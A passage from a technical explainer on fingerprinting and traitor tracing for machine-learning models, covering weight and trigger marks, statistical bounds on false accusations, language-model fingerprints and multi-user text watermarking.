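In the experiments, the chance of accusing any innocent recipient must stay below 10⁻³ per investigation. With 10 recipients, L = ln(10/10⁻³) = 9.21, which determines the threshold.

If innocents' scores had tails no heavier than a bell curve's, a threshold of √(2 × 512 × L) = 97.1 would be enough. This is about 4.3 standard deviations above an innocent's average score of zero. But a single mark can add as much as √599 = 24.5 points, a quarter of the threshold, so the bell curve may be misleading. Karim and colleagues therefore treat 97.1 only as a candidate threshold.

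A threshold that is safe for every possible word and every set of biases has to allow for these large contributions. Using Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of both the variance and the largest single contribution, it is

24.5L/3 + √((24.5L/3)² + 2 × 512 × L) ≈ 198.

This guarantee holds in advance, but it makes colluders much harder to catch. At the earlier estimate of 0.64 points per mark, a coalition shares about 326 points, so two colluders would have about 163 each, above 97.1 but well below 198.

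The certificate avoids this problem by checking the lower threshold against the word the distributor recovered. To see why the word matters, suppose for simplicity that all 512 marks have the same bias and the threshold is 97.1.

| Bias and recovered word | Bound on the chance of naming any innocent |
|---|---|
| Bias 0.5, any word | 0.09% |
| Bias 0.1, all 0s | 0.01% |
| Bias 0.1, all 1s | 0.34% |

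With a bias of 0.1, an innocent recipient gains 3 points for sharing a recovered 1, so a few chance matches can produce a high score. Sharing a recovered 0 adds only ⅓ of a point, which makes very high scores much less likely. The certificate would pass for the first two rows and fail for the third, where the bound exceeds the permitted 0.1 percent.

If a score passes the threshold but the certificate fails, the distributor has only a lead and must not present it as a certified accusation. The certificate checker uses interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower limits instead of rounded values, so rounding errors cannot turn a failure into a pass.

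Karim and colleagues also calculate a threshold of 111.0, which keeps the risk of a false accusation below 10⁻³ on average over the random choice of biases. With this threshold, the chance of missing a coalition of one or two is below 1 percent, but only if random errors affect no more than 4 percent of the marks. In the experiments, the error rate was 11 to 14 percent where colluders' codewords agreed, so the guarantee of catching at least one colluder doesn't apply to those networks, although the protection of innocents still does.

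### How often it named the right recipient

Karim and colleagues tested the certificates on weight marks in 16 separately trained sets of ten copies. They examined all ten single copies and all 45 possible pairs from each set, averaging the two copies in each pair. The distributor named the right recipient for all 160 single copies. It named one of the two colluders and nobody innocent for 712 of the 720 pairs, and no one for the other eight. All 880 certificates for accusations passed.

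The rule in this test was slightly stricter than the one in the example above because it reserved half of the permitted risk for a second test, which looks for recipients who have tried to reverse their own marks. This raised the threshold for accusations from 97.1 to about 100.7.

The absence of false accusations is encouraging, but it cannot confirm such a small error rate, because 880 investigations with a risk of 10⁻³ each would produce fewer than one false accusation on average. The investigations were also not independent, since all the copies came from the same 16 sets. The evidence that the risk is below 10⁻³ comes from the mathematical bound.

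The next table is from a separate experiment with larger coalitions and no certificates. It shows how often the distributor named at least one colluder and no innocent recipients.

| Colluders | Weight marks, navigation | Weight marks, photographs | Feature marks, navigation | Feature marks, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
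| 8 | At most 15% | 0% | 76% | 100% |

The weight marks fail as the theory predicts. Three colluders share the 326 points, about 109 each, and reading errors lower many of their scores below the threshold of 97.1. Five colluders get only about 65 each. Feature marks do better mainly because there are four times as many of them, so five colluders would get about 261 points each, against a threshold of about 194. In every column, the failures were missed colluders, and the distributor never named an innocent station.

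Karim and colleagues ran a block-design scheme modelled on DeepMarks through the same experiment. The scheme falsely accused at least one innocent recipient in 50 percent of all coalitions and in 58 percent of those within its design limit. The original DeepMarks tests found no false accusations within the limit, but in those tests the distributor read every mark correctly. The distributor could not do this in the federated networks, so keeping within the limit did not protect innocent recipients.

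Weight marks lowered the copies' accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and feature marks lowered it by 4.8 points for navigation and 6.1 for photographs. These figures come from short tests in which the classifier chose between five categories. When it chose between all six kinds of interference, its recognition rate fell by 10.9 points on average and by 18 points for the worst affected kind. These losses are large for a safety system. The shared model on the server keeps its accuracy, but the stations have to work with the marked copies.

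### Losing the marks, and losing the guarantee

A leaker can also train a new network to imitate the marked one, a process called distillation, and pass on the new network. Distillation erased the weight marks in ZK-Trace and in every competing weight-marking scheme that Karim and colleagues tested. Feature marks usually survived if the new network learned to reproduce the old one's internal responses, but not if it learned only from the final answers. Some recipients who tampered with their own marks also escaped both tests. These attacks removed marks without turning them into another station's, and no experiment led to an accusation against an innocent station.

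A more serious danger for innocent recipients is that the certificate assumes their codewords are independent. If colluders or an investigator had used Cleo's codeword in either of the ways described earlier, the certificate could still pass even though the calculated risk would be meaningless. Karim and colleagues generated their codewords from a fixed key so that others could repeat the experiments, but a real distributor would need a secret key.

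The results also may not hold for real monitoring stations, because all ten simulated stations used recordings from a single measurement campaign. When Karim and colleagues imitated differences between receivers, tracing succeeded in all 100 trials, but the distributor's ability to isolate a single leaker fell towards chance. They define isolation as naming the leaker and no innocent recipient, so the distributor may have named innocent recipients alongside the leaker. They recommend calculating a new certificate for every leak from a new site.

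### What the registry and credentials add

When a station joins, the server records a cryptographic commitment to the station's credential, identity marks and tracing codeword. The commitment hides these values but prevents anyone from changing them later. A judge holds the information needed to open it. If the server accuses Cleo, the judge can check that the codeword is the one registered for her and recalculate the score. The server therefore can't invent a codeword for her after seeing the leak. The judge's check rejected substituted evidence in all ten tests.

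However, the commitment doesn't include the biases. The server must fix those in advance too, or it could skew the scores with false biases, as described in the previous section.

Each station also has a secret linked to its public credential. Using a zero-knowledge proof, which gives ZK-Trace its name, it can prove that it knows the secret without revealing it. The proof takes about 37 seconds to produce and is tied to one exact version of the model, so nobody can reuse it for another. It prevents an outsider from posing as Cleo in a dispute, but it doesn't show whether she leaked the model, because guilty and innocent stations can both produce it.

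Neither safeguard protects Cleo from the server. The server fine-tunes her copy, so it has the finished file with her marks in it. If a dishonest employee or a hacker leaks that file, the codeword will match the registry, her score will pass the threshold and the certificate may well pass too. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot distinguish this from a leak by Cleo, and assume the server is honest. A signed delivery receipt would prove that she received her copy, but not that hers was the copy that leaked.

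## Tracing a model by its answers

A distributor can read marks in a model's weights, as ZK-Trace does, only after obtaining the leaked file. Someone who runs a stolen classifier as an online service keeps the file private, so outsiders can only send inputs and see which labels come back. Black-box tracing works from those labels alone. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) suggests using black-box tracing first, to identify one colluder and justify a demand for the file. The distributor can then examine the weights to look for the other colluders.

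### Labels as a codeword

The distributor chooses a set of inputs, called triggers, and trains each copy to give its own assigned label to each one. Images of random noise work well because they have no correct label. Each trigger is one position in the copy's codeword, and the assigned label is the symbol in that position, so a classifier that recognises ten kinds of object provides an alphabet of ten symbols. Ana's codeword might start with truck, cat and ship, while Ben's starts with ship, ship and dog.

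In an earlier method, each recipient has their own triggers. With ten labels, an unrelated model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right answers to six of Cleo's triggers. But the distributor doesn't know whom to suspect, and testing all 100 recipients' triggers takes about 600 queries. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González use the same triggers for everyone and vary only the labels. Every answer is evidence for or against each of the 100 recipients, so the distributor needs only about 18 queries on average to identify a leaker who acted alone.

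Using few queries saves money if the service charges for them. It also exposes fewer triggers to the leaker, who can retrain the model to give random labels for any trigger they recognise. This risk is greater with a shared set of triggers, since a trigger spoiled in one case may be useless against other leakers. A distributor can prepare more triggers than it needs and keep some for later investigations.

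### Scoring one answer

The distributor draws secret biases and then recipients' labels, as in Tardos's binary code, but each trigger has a separate bias for every label. These biases come from a Dirichlet distribution. A parameter κ controls how uneven they are, and a cutoff τ keeps each one above a minimum.

If the suspect model returns a label with bias p, every recipient who holds that label gains √((1 − p)/p) points and everybody else loses √(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the model answers "ship" to a trigger:

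| Recipient | Assigned label | Change if the bias of "ship" is 0.02 | Change if the bias of "ship" is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Truck | −1/7 | −1 |
| Ben | Ship | +7 | +1 |
| Cleo | Cat | −1/7 | −1 |

As with binary marks, rare matches count most, and an innocent's average change is zero with a variance of 1, whatever the bias.

The distributor can update the scores after every answer and stop as soon as somebody's score passes a threshold. After t answers, the threshold is

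Z(t) = L/(3√τ) + √(L²/(9τ) + 2tL), where L = ln(1/ε).

The accusation threshold comes from Škorić and Oosterwijk's *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*, which uses Bernstein's inequality to bound the scores. With ten labels, a cutoff of 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 95 points after 10 answers, 116 after 100 and 141 after 250. One answer can add at most just under 10 points, so the distributor needs at least ten answers to accuse anybody.

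### What the one-in-a-million figure covers

The error ε applies to one innocent recipient and one value of t. With 20 recipients, the risk of accusing at least one innocent recipient at that value of t is therefore up to 20 in a million.

The bound does not cover checking after every query. With 250 queries, an innocent recipient then has 250 chances to pass the threshold. Adding up the risks over all 250 checks and 20 recipients gives a limit of 0.5 percent per investigation instead of 0.002 percent. As in dynamic tracing, this sum overstates the risk, but the formula does not show that the true risk is below 0.002 percent.

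The factor-of-two bound for repeated checks in *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* requires a fixed threshold. Here the threshold rises, so a recipient could pass it early and be below it at the end. The distributor can solve this by using the final value, 141, from the first query, although easy cases then take more queries. With the threshold fixed, Doob's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to running totals, shows that the original bound already covers all 250 checks.

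In 2023, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González also used a test that Abraham Wald designed in the 1940s for evidence that arrives piece by piece. After each answer, the distributor calculates how much more likely each recipient's scores would be if the recipient were a colluder rather than innocent. It accuses a recipient whose ratio reaches about a million, and clears the model if everyone's ratio falls below about a thousandth. *Optimal sequential fingerprinting* (2015) shows that Wald's test and the dynamic Tardos scheme are both asymptotically optimal when the distributor generates the code in advance.

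Wald's test allows for repeated checks, and an innocent recipient's chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of a million is at most one in a million. This holds even if the distributor has misjudged how colluders score, but the distributor must know how innocent recipients score. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González estimated both from simulated coalitions, so the guarantee depends on how accurately they estimated innocent recipients' scores. They also accused anyone who passed a threshold based on the Bernstein bound, so either test could lead to a false accusation.

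### When the merged model gives a label no colluder holds

Suppose Ana's copy labels a trigger "truck" and Ben's labels it "ship". Under the marking assumption, a model made by averaging their copies must output one of those two labels, but a neural network may output "dog". The violation rate is the share of triggers for which a merged model outputs a label that none of the colluders' copies gives.

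Violations mostly help the colluders. If "dog" has a bias of 0.2, Ana and Ben each lose half a point instead of gaining points between them. An innocent recipient who holds "dog" gains 2 points, but the other innocents each lose half a point, so the average change for innocents is still zero. The more violations there are, the more triggers the distributor needs to catch the coalition.

Innocent recipients are at risk if the stray answers follow a pattern that matches somebody's labels. A model that has lost its marks still answers every trigger, and it may answer "dog" whenever the noise looks slightly like a dog. If Cleo's label is "dog" for many of those triggers, her score rises each time. The violation rate doesn't capture this risk because it measures only whether the colluders' labels are missing, not whose labels replaced them.

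### Early tests on handwritten digits

The 2023 experiments used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González trained 100 marked copies with 1,000 triggers, averaged the copies held by randomly chosen coalitions and measured the violation rate. They also tried fine-tuning the averaged model or pruning it by setting 80 percent of its weights to zero.

| Leaked model | One leaker | Two colluders | Six colluders |
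|---|---|---|---|
| No further changes | 0% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 2.3% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Pruned | 19.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

With two colluders, a model that guessed at random would have a violation rate of 80 to 90 percent. By that standard, most of the marks survived even pruning. The distributor always caught someone, though it needed more queries after changes like this. Tracing worked only if all the copies started from the same initial weights, and it worked less well when the triggers were real digits, because merged models tended to read them correctly.

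The method failed when the recipients trained the model together. In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024), Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González gave 100 recipients marked copies of the same small network and let them improve it through federated learning. Each copy learned its own trigger labels almost perfectly. But when two recipients averaged their copies, the distributor missed them in 497 of 500 trials, and it missed all 500 groups of six.

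Part of the problem was that the recipients trained on marked copies, so their updates contained traces of the marks, which the distributor then spread to everybody. Very few neurons responded strongly to the triggers, and Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González suspect that each copy's marks sat in a small, weak part of the network that averaging easily disrupted. To spread the marks across more of the network, they switched off a random fifth of the neurons at each training step, a standard technique called dropout. With dropout, the distributor caught a member of every coalition tested.

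If Ana leaks a copy, these traces could also make Cleo look like the source. ZK-Trace avoids this by adding its secret marks after the shared training. But a recipient can then leak an earlier version that has no marks, so Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González add marks throughout the training.

### How BlackCATT trains the copies

Dropout did not make the marks survive collusion in larger networks. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Pérez-González and three colleagues changed the training instead. The distributor holds all the copies, so it can simulate collusion before it happens:

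1. **Update.** The distributor averages the changes that recipients made during their own training and adds this average to every copy. It doesn't replace the copies with a single shared model, which would erase their marks.
2. **Simulated collusion.** It trains each copy on its assigned labels. It also averages the copy with those of five other recipients, one at a time, and trains it so that each merged model gives a label held by one of the two. If Ana and Ben's merged model already leans towards Ben's label, the training strengthens that label.
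3. **Adapted triggers.** It adjusts the trigger images slightly so that the copies find their assigned labels easier to give. The copies can then differ less from one another and still give different answers.

Some networks have layers that rescale signals using averages from the training data. In these networks, the copies became so different that an update that improved one could harm another. The distributor therefore also shows the copies 500 unlabelled paintings and penalises any copy whose answers differ from the average model's. The paintings are unrelated to the classifier's task, so the distributor doesn't need any of the recipients' data.

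### Which coalitions it catches

The main experiments had 20 recipients, 250 triggers and ε = 10⁻⁶. They used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten labels and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. The next table shows how often, in 100 random trials, the distributor failed to identify any member of the coalition when it used the triggers from the same training round as the leaked model.

| Round of the leak | CIFAR-10, two colluders | CIFAR-10, five colluders | CIFAR-100, two colluders | CIFAR-100, five colluders |
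|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 63% | 100% | 8% | 82% |
| 500 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 55% | 0% | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

Each match is stronger evidence when there are a hundred possible labels, which probably helped on CIFAR-100. But the two tests also used different networks, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 for CIFAR-100, so the difference isn't due to the labels alone.

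If the colluders pruned the merged model and retrained it on all their data, detection remained likely for up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and up to four on CIFAR-100. Heavier pruning helped them escape but made the model less accurate. Choosing whole layers at random from different copies was not much more effective than averaging, even though the distributor had not simulated this attack during training.

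The scheme is weak against early leaks because the model becomes useful before its marks are reliable. At round 250, the CIFAR-10 model already classified 86.5 percent of images correctly, compared with 87.6 percent at the end. On CIFAR-100, adjusting the triggers five times per round instead of once let the distributor catch two colluders half the time by round 125 instead of round 255, and the model's best accuracy fell only from 70.5 to 69.5 percent.

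The triggers also change during training, and models leaked earlier respond poorly to later triggers. On CIFAR-10, the distributor missed every pair that leaked the round-250 model when it tested with the final triggers. It could keep the old triggers and test with several versions, but it should then divide ε among the versions.

### The false-accusation tests

With κ = 0.5 and ε = 10⁻⁶, no experiment produced a false accusation. That is weak evidence about such a small risk, so the researchers also set ε to 10⁻¹ to make errors common enough to count. They tested leaked models from groups of 20, 40 and 60 recipients, with 100 random coalitions for the smallest group and 500 for the others. They also tested 250 models that they had trained separately and never marked, as if each were a suspected leak from the group of 60.

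| Test at ε = 10⁻¹ | One leaker | Two colluders | Five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent accused, 20 recipients | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Innocent accused, 40 recipients | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Innocent accused, 60 recipients | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

For the unrelated models, the rate was 0.084, which means that 21 of the 250 led to a false accusation.

The absence of false accusations with one or two colluders is less reassuring than it looks, because the distributor stops at the first accusation and names only the highest scorer if several people pass the threshold together. The threshold is so low that a lone leaker passes it after a few queries, before an innocent recipient has had much chance to. Five colluders gain points more slowly, so innocent recipients have more queries in which to pass the threshold.

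An unrelated model is the better test of the threshold because there is no colluder to end the test early. It is also the more common case for a distributor who checks many suspicious services, which lowers the share of accusations that are correct. *BlackCATT* compares the rate of 0.084 with the permitted 0.1 and finds them close, but 0.084 is the rate per investigation, while the limit of 0.1 applies to each recipient. Divided among 60 recipients, 0.084 is an average of 0.0014 each, about one-seventieth of the limit. However, if all 21 accusations had named the same recipient, that recipient's rate would have been 0.084.

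### Why optimised triggers weaken the guarantee

The bound on false accusations requires the leaked model's answers to be independent of innocent recipients' labels. This is a reasonable assumption with fixed noise images and separately trained copies. In BlackCATT, however, the distributor adjusts the triggers using every recipient's labels, including Cleo's. If many recipients hold "dog" for a trigger, the adjustments may make the image look more like a dog, and even a model without marks may then answer "dog".

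The simulated collusions create another link. When the distributor pairs Ana's copy with Cleo's, it trains Ana's copy partly on Cleo's labels. Ana may then leak a model that depends on Cleo's labels, even though she has never seen Cleo's copy.

The researchers saw this kind of danger when they tried κ = 100, which gives all the labels for a trigger nearly equal biases. This setting had looked better in the 2023 tests because the distributor needed fewer queries, apparently since merged models tend to give the label that most colluders hold. But in BlackCATT it repeatedly led to false accusations of particular recipients. This happened mainly with VGG16, when colluders pruned the merged model heavily and then retrained it. The resulting model had lost most of its marks but had relearned its ordinary patterns of classification.

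With 20 recipients and ten equally likely labels, the most common label for a trigger has about 4.4 holders on average. Suppose the adjustments make each trigger resemble its most common label, and a model without marks always gives that label. An average recipient then matches about 55 of the 250 answers instead of 25. With biases near 0.1, each match adds 3 points and each miss subtracts ⅓, so the average recipient scores about 99. The threshold is 141, so someone with 68 matches would be accused. That person would be accused again the next time, because the triggers and labels would be the same.

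Setting κ to 0.5 reduces this danger because it makes the biases more uneven. A label that many recipients hold then usually has a high bias, so matching it adds few points. By comparison, at a bias of 0.5, a match adds one point and a miss subtracts one.

*BlackCATT* also cites a theoretical warning about high values of κ. *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes* (Simone and Škorić, 2011) shows that when κ is above ½, colluders can lower their own scores by choosing the label that the fewest of them hold. Its calculations set the accusation threshold at a colluder's average score, so lower colluder scores bring the threshold down and raise the false-accusation rate. BlackCATT's threshold doesn't depend on colluders' scores, and its bound holds for any κ when answers are independent. A loss of independence therefore better explains the repeated accusations.

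### How much testing a 10⁻⁶ claim needs

If 250 independent tests produce no false accusations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Confirming a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ this way would take about three million tests without a false accusation.

The tests at 10⁻¹ don't fill this gap. With a hundred labels and a cutoff of 0.001, the threshold after 250 answers is about 66 points at 10⁻¹ and 313 at 10⁻⁶. The small number of errors at 66 points suggests that most innocent recipients' scores behave roughly as expected, but it doesn't show how often a score would reach 313. That depends on rare patterns in the triggers and labels, which may affect only one or two people.

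Running more trials with the same copies wouldn't solve the problem either, because a thousand random coalitions from a group of 20 all involve the same 20 lists of labels and the same triggers. If nobody's list happens to match the triggers' biases, every trial may end without a false accusation, but the next group of recipients may include someone whose list does match. The distributor would have to repeat the training many times with new labels.

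Meerwald and Furon's method for estimating very small probabilities would miss this danger. It scores newly generated codewords against the leaked one, but new lists of labels would not have influenced the triggers, so they would score like innocents for whom independence holds. A better check would be to train extra copies for imaginary recipients and never issue them. Their labels would influence the triggers just as Cleo's do, so a high score for an imaginary recipient would suggest that real innocents are at risk too.

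## Language models, generated text and image models

A language model can continue a prompt in countless ways, which leaves far more room for marks than a classifier has, since a classifier can answer a trigger only with a label from a fixed list. The text a language model writes may also need to be traced, as well as copies of the model. If a company that received a copy runs it as an unauthorised service, the distributor sends it secret prompts to find out whose copy it is. If somebody with an account on a hosted model uses it to write scam messages, no copy has leaked, and the provider has to mark everything the model writes in order to trace the messages to the account.

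### Secret prompts with unusual answers

A distributor can train each copy to continue certain secret prompts in an assigned way, much as it trains a classifier on triggers. It needs many of these prompt–response pairs, because using one as evidence may reveal it, and hosts (recipients who run the model as a service) can then filter out the prompt. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) advises distributors to assume, as the worst case, that each pair works only once.

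Older methods could not supply enough pairs of prompts and responses. Hosts can easily filter out prompts made of random words. Ordinary sentences are harder to spot, but the older methods paired them with random responses, such as a remark about the architect Le Corbusier after a sentence about proteins. Beyond about 256 such pairs, the model got noticeably worse at other tasks.

Nasery and colleagues choose responses that are unusual but still sensible:

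1. A language model writes a short English prompt of 16 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. The distributor lists every possible next token in order of the probability that the unmarked model gives it. It sets aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80 percent of the probability.
3. It picks one of the next three tokens at random and trains the model to give that token.

For the prompt "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", the assigned response begins with "as" instead of the more obvious "in". The unmarked model gave the chosen tokens an average probability of 1.4 percent, so training has to change the model relatively little. To limit side effects, Nasery and colleagues also move the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values after each training step and mix ordinary text from the unmarked model into the training data.

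They fitted 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, without a large drop in its scores on six standard tests. The next table shows how many pairs survived various changes.

| Change to the marked model | Pairs trained in | Pairs that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on general instructions | 1,024 | 77% |
| Further training on general instructions | 8,192 | Over 60% |
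| Equal average with the unmarked original | 1,024 | 74% |
| Average with 80% weight on the unmarked original | 1,024 | 12% |
| Host adds its own instructions to every prompt | 1,024 | 55% |

Including a variety of such instructions in the training raised the last figure to 98.5 percent.

The distributor must also avoid claiming a model that isn't its own. Each response is a secret random choice among three tokens, so an unmarked model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching it, however similar the model is to the distributor's. If the distributor tests M pairs, chooses each response from k tokens and claims any model that matches at least m of them, the risk of a wrong claim is at most

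e^(−2(m − M/k)²/M).

With 60 matches out of 100 and k = 3, the bound is about 7 in 10 million. It concerns who owns the model, not which recipient leaked it.

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) also addresses ownership, but without assigned responses. The distributor trains the model on 100 ordinary news texts and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them. The check requires the suspect model's word probabilities, which many services don't reveal.

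### Licences backed by deposits

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) uses secret pairs of prompts and responses to enforce licences. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", and the aim is to let hosts run a model on their own computers while its owner keeps control over how they use it. In the first version, each host pays a deposit and agrees to report every query to a central platform. Inspectors send secret prompts to the host's public service. If the service returns the assigned response and the platform has no record of the query, the host loses its deposit.

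If a host leaves a share α of its queries unreported, n inspections catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With 10 percent unreported, 50 inspections catch it 99.5 percent of the time. The formula does not measure the risk of false accusation. A host whose honest report was lost would look exactly like a cheat, so an innocent host's protection depends on the platform's records.

### Hosts that compare their answers

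If each host's copy of the model has its own pairs of secret prompts and assigned responses, a response can also identify the host. But hosts can run several copies side by side and compare the answers. When no two copies share a pair, only one of three copies gives the assigned response to any secret prompt, so a coalition with three copies can hide every mark by always returning the majority answer.

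Nasery and colleagues therefore include each pair in each copy at random, with probability p. The distributor sends all the prompts. Whenever it receives an assigned response, it adds one point to the score of every recipient whose copy contains that pair. It then names the recipient with the highest score.

In their experiments with 2,048 copies, coalitions of three and p = 0.243, this almost always identified a colluder once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy. The table shows the average scores expected with 2,048 pairs if copies without a given pair all give the same ordinary answer.

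| What the three hosts do when their copies disagree | Assigned responses given | Each colluder's score | An innocent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| Give the majority answer | 304 | 212 | 74 |
| Give the minority answer | 885 | 315 | 215 |

Colluders who refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree reveal the fewest pairs, but every revealed pair is in all three colluders' copies. Giving the minority answer reveals many more pairs, most of which are in only one colluder's copy. This brings innocent recipients' scores closer to the colluders', so a coalition can benefit from giving more assigned responses than it has to.

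The accompanying proof assumes that the coalition must give any answer on which all its copies agree. For n recipients, a collusion limit c and a permitted error δ, it shows that a number of pairs proportional to

2ᶜ × c^(c+1) × log(n/δ)

is enough. The argument has three steps:

- The distributor sets p = 1/(2c), so a given pair is in all c colluders' copies with probability 1/(2c)ᶜ. The coalition cannot avoid giving these responses, and each one adds a point to every colluder's score.
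- If there are F such pairs, a particular innocent ties with or beats the highest-scoring colluder with probability at most e^(−F/2c), whatever other responses the coalition gives.
- Adding up this risk over all n recipients shows how large F must be, and the distributor uses enough pairs to make a smaller F very unlikely.

The number of pairs grows slowly with the number of copies but very fast with the size of the coalition. The following figures use the constants in the proof, with 2,048 copies and an error of 1 in 1,000.

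| Collusion limit | Pairs in total | Pairs in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,950 | 490 |
| 3 | 39,500 | 6,600 |
| 4 | 1 million | 125,000 |
| 5 | 30 million | 3 million |

Going from 2,048 copies to a million would add only about 40 percent. But the largest number of pairs tested in one model was 24,576, so in practice the proof covers three colluders. Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to stay small because running five models costs five times as much as running one. That cost applies to hosts who compare answers, but hosts who average their weights into a single model only have to run that model. The merging tests in the first table combined a marked copy with an unmarked model, so they don't show what happens when two marked copies are averaged.

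### What the coalition result promises innocents

The error δ bounds both false accusation and failed detection. The distributor always names the highest scorer, so whenever it misses the coalition, it accuses an innocent recipient. The guarantees against false accusation and failed detection therefore both depend on the collusion limit.

Suppose the distributor uses 1,950 pairs to protect against two colluders, but five hosts collude and refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree. On average, all five copies share only about two pairs. If the distributor receives two assigned responses, about 128 innocent recipients also have both pairs and tie with the colluders for the highest score.

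A threshold would remove this danger. If the distributor receives T assigned responses, an innocent's score averages pT. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score reaches pT + √(T ln(1/ε)/2) with probability at most ε. With p = ¼, T = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁹, the distributor would accuse only recipients with at least 58 points. As with Tardos's code, this would protect innocents from coalitions of any size, provided the responses are independent of which pairs the innocents have. It would also protect them when the tested model is unrelated to any recipient.

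The assumption about unanimous answers is also fragile. If further training leaves 77 percent of the pairs working in each copy, and the losses are independent, only 46 percent of the pairs shared by a coalition of three copies still work in all three. Nasery and colleagues leave this combination of attacks to future work. Hosts could also include an unmarked model in the comparison and refuse to answer whenever it disagrees with their copies.

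### Tracing text to an account

Hosted models raise a different problem, because the user never has a copy. Providers can already watermark text by using a secret key to steer the random choices a model makes between plausible words. Anyone with the key can then detect that the model wrote the text, but not for whom. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, extend this to identify the user, even if several users combine their texts:

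1. The provider gives each user a codeword from a fingerprinting code. For each position of the code, it creates two watermarking keys, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. The model writes in blocks, each long enough to carry a detectable watermark. For every block, the provider picks a position at random and uses the key that matches the user's symbol there.
3. To trace a text, the provider tests it with every key. If it detects the 1 key for position 17, it reads a 1 there. If it detects neither key, the symbol is missing.
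4. It then applies the code's tracing algorithm to the recovered word.

Suppose Ana and Ben both have a 1 in position 17. The provider never used the 0 key for that position in any text they received, so any text they piece together will almost certainly not contain the 0 key's watermark. The marking assumption, which film distributors have to accept without proof, therefore follows here from the reliability of the underlying watermark.

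### Why missing symbols need a special code

Because each block carries one randomly chosen position of the codeword, a text may repeat some positions and miss others. An ordinary fingerprinting code gives no guarantee when positions are missing, so the text would have to be long enough to include every position.

By the earlier estimate, a code for two colluders needs 415 marks. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, filling all 415 positions with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure takes about 11,100 blocks. Even if 50 words were enough for a block, that would be 555,000 words, the length of several novels. If the provider instead doubles the code to 830 marks and allows half of them to be missing, about 790 blocks are enough, or about 40,000 words.

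Cohen and colleagues therefore use a robust code, which still works when colluders erase a fixed share of the symbols, as in the key-tracing schemes where colluders leave out keys. The code with the best proven growth in length has very large constants. They thought the discrete Tardos code by Nuida and colleagues looked much more efficient, but could not work out its details to their satisfaction. They prove their results but do not test the scheme on a working language model, so it is unclear how much text would be needed for tracing in practice.

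A text that is too short to trace can still be recognised as machine-written, because one intact block is enough to detect a watermark.

### What the text watermark guarantees

The soundness guarantee covers text written without the model. The chance that the provider detects a watermark in such text is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the keys get longer. The provider accuses nobody unless it detects a watermark.

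A separate robustness guarantee covers text made from the model's output. If at most c users collude and their text contains enough blocks of that output, the chance that the provider accuses nobody or accuses an innocent user is negligible. The blocks can be in any order and mixed with other writing. How much each block can be edited depends on the underlying watermark.

The robustness theorem does not guarantee protection for innocent users if the coalition exceeds the limit or the text has too few blocks. A code with a fixed threshold, such as Tardos's, could still protect them, because even then the recovered word is independent of an innocent user's codeword.

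That independence is easier to lose with text than with model copies, because people publish text. If Cleo posts an article she wrote with the model, a scammer can paste passages from it into fraudulent messages. The provider will then find her symbols in those messages, although she had nothing to do with the fraud. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes colluders see only the model's answers to their own accounts.

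Earlier guarantees covered only a single prompt. A watermarking scheme could pass a single-prompt test even if it stopped marking its output whenever the prompt already contained watermarked text. A user could then get an unmarked copy of an answer by pasting it into a second prompt and asking the model to repeat it. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee covers users who choose each prompt after seeing the previous answers. They also prove that an existing scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir meets this stricter requirement.

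The underlying watermark must be undetectable to anyone without the keys, but most text watermarks don't meet this requirement. If colluders could recognise which key marked each block, they could publish only blocks that carry the same position, and the provider would recover only one symbol. Without undetectability, Cohen and colleagues can guarantee tracing only if the published text contains nearly everything the colluders got from the model.

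### Making merged copies useless

Fei and colleagues' defence for image generators tries to prevent collusion instead of tracing it. They argue that a model may not have room for the long codewords that tracing requires, and that tracing can start only after the colluders have made a working model. The first reason is strong in their case, because their images carry 48 marks, about a ninth of the estimated number needed for two colluders. The second matters most when a single leak does lasting damage.

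One method adds a small module to the part of the generator that produces the final image. A separate network turns each recipient's 48 marks into settings for this module, so the distributor can issue new copies without retraining. The distributor disguises the module differently in each copy with the reordering and rescaling described earlier, and also flips the signs of some weights.

These changes cancel out within each copy, but not when the weights of different copies are averaged. Suppose one channel in Ana's copy multiplies a signal by 2 and then by 3, while the same channel in Ben's copy multiplies it by −2 and then by −3. Each copy multiplies the signal by 6, but if Ana and Ben average their weights, both multipliers become 0 and the signal disappears.

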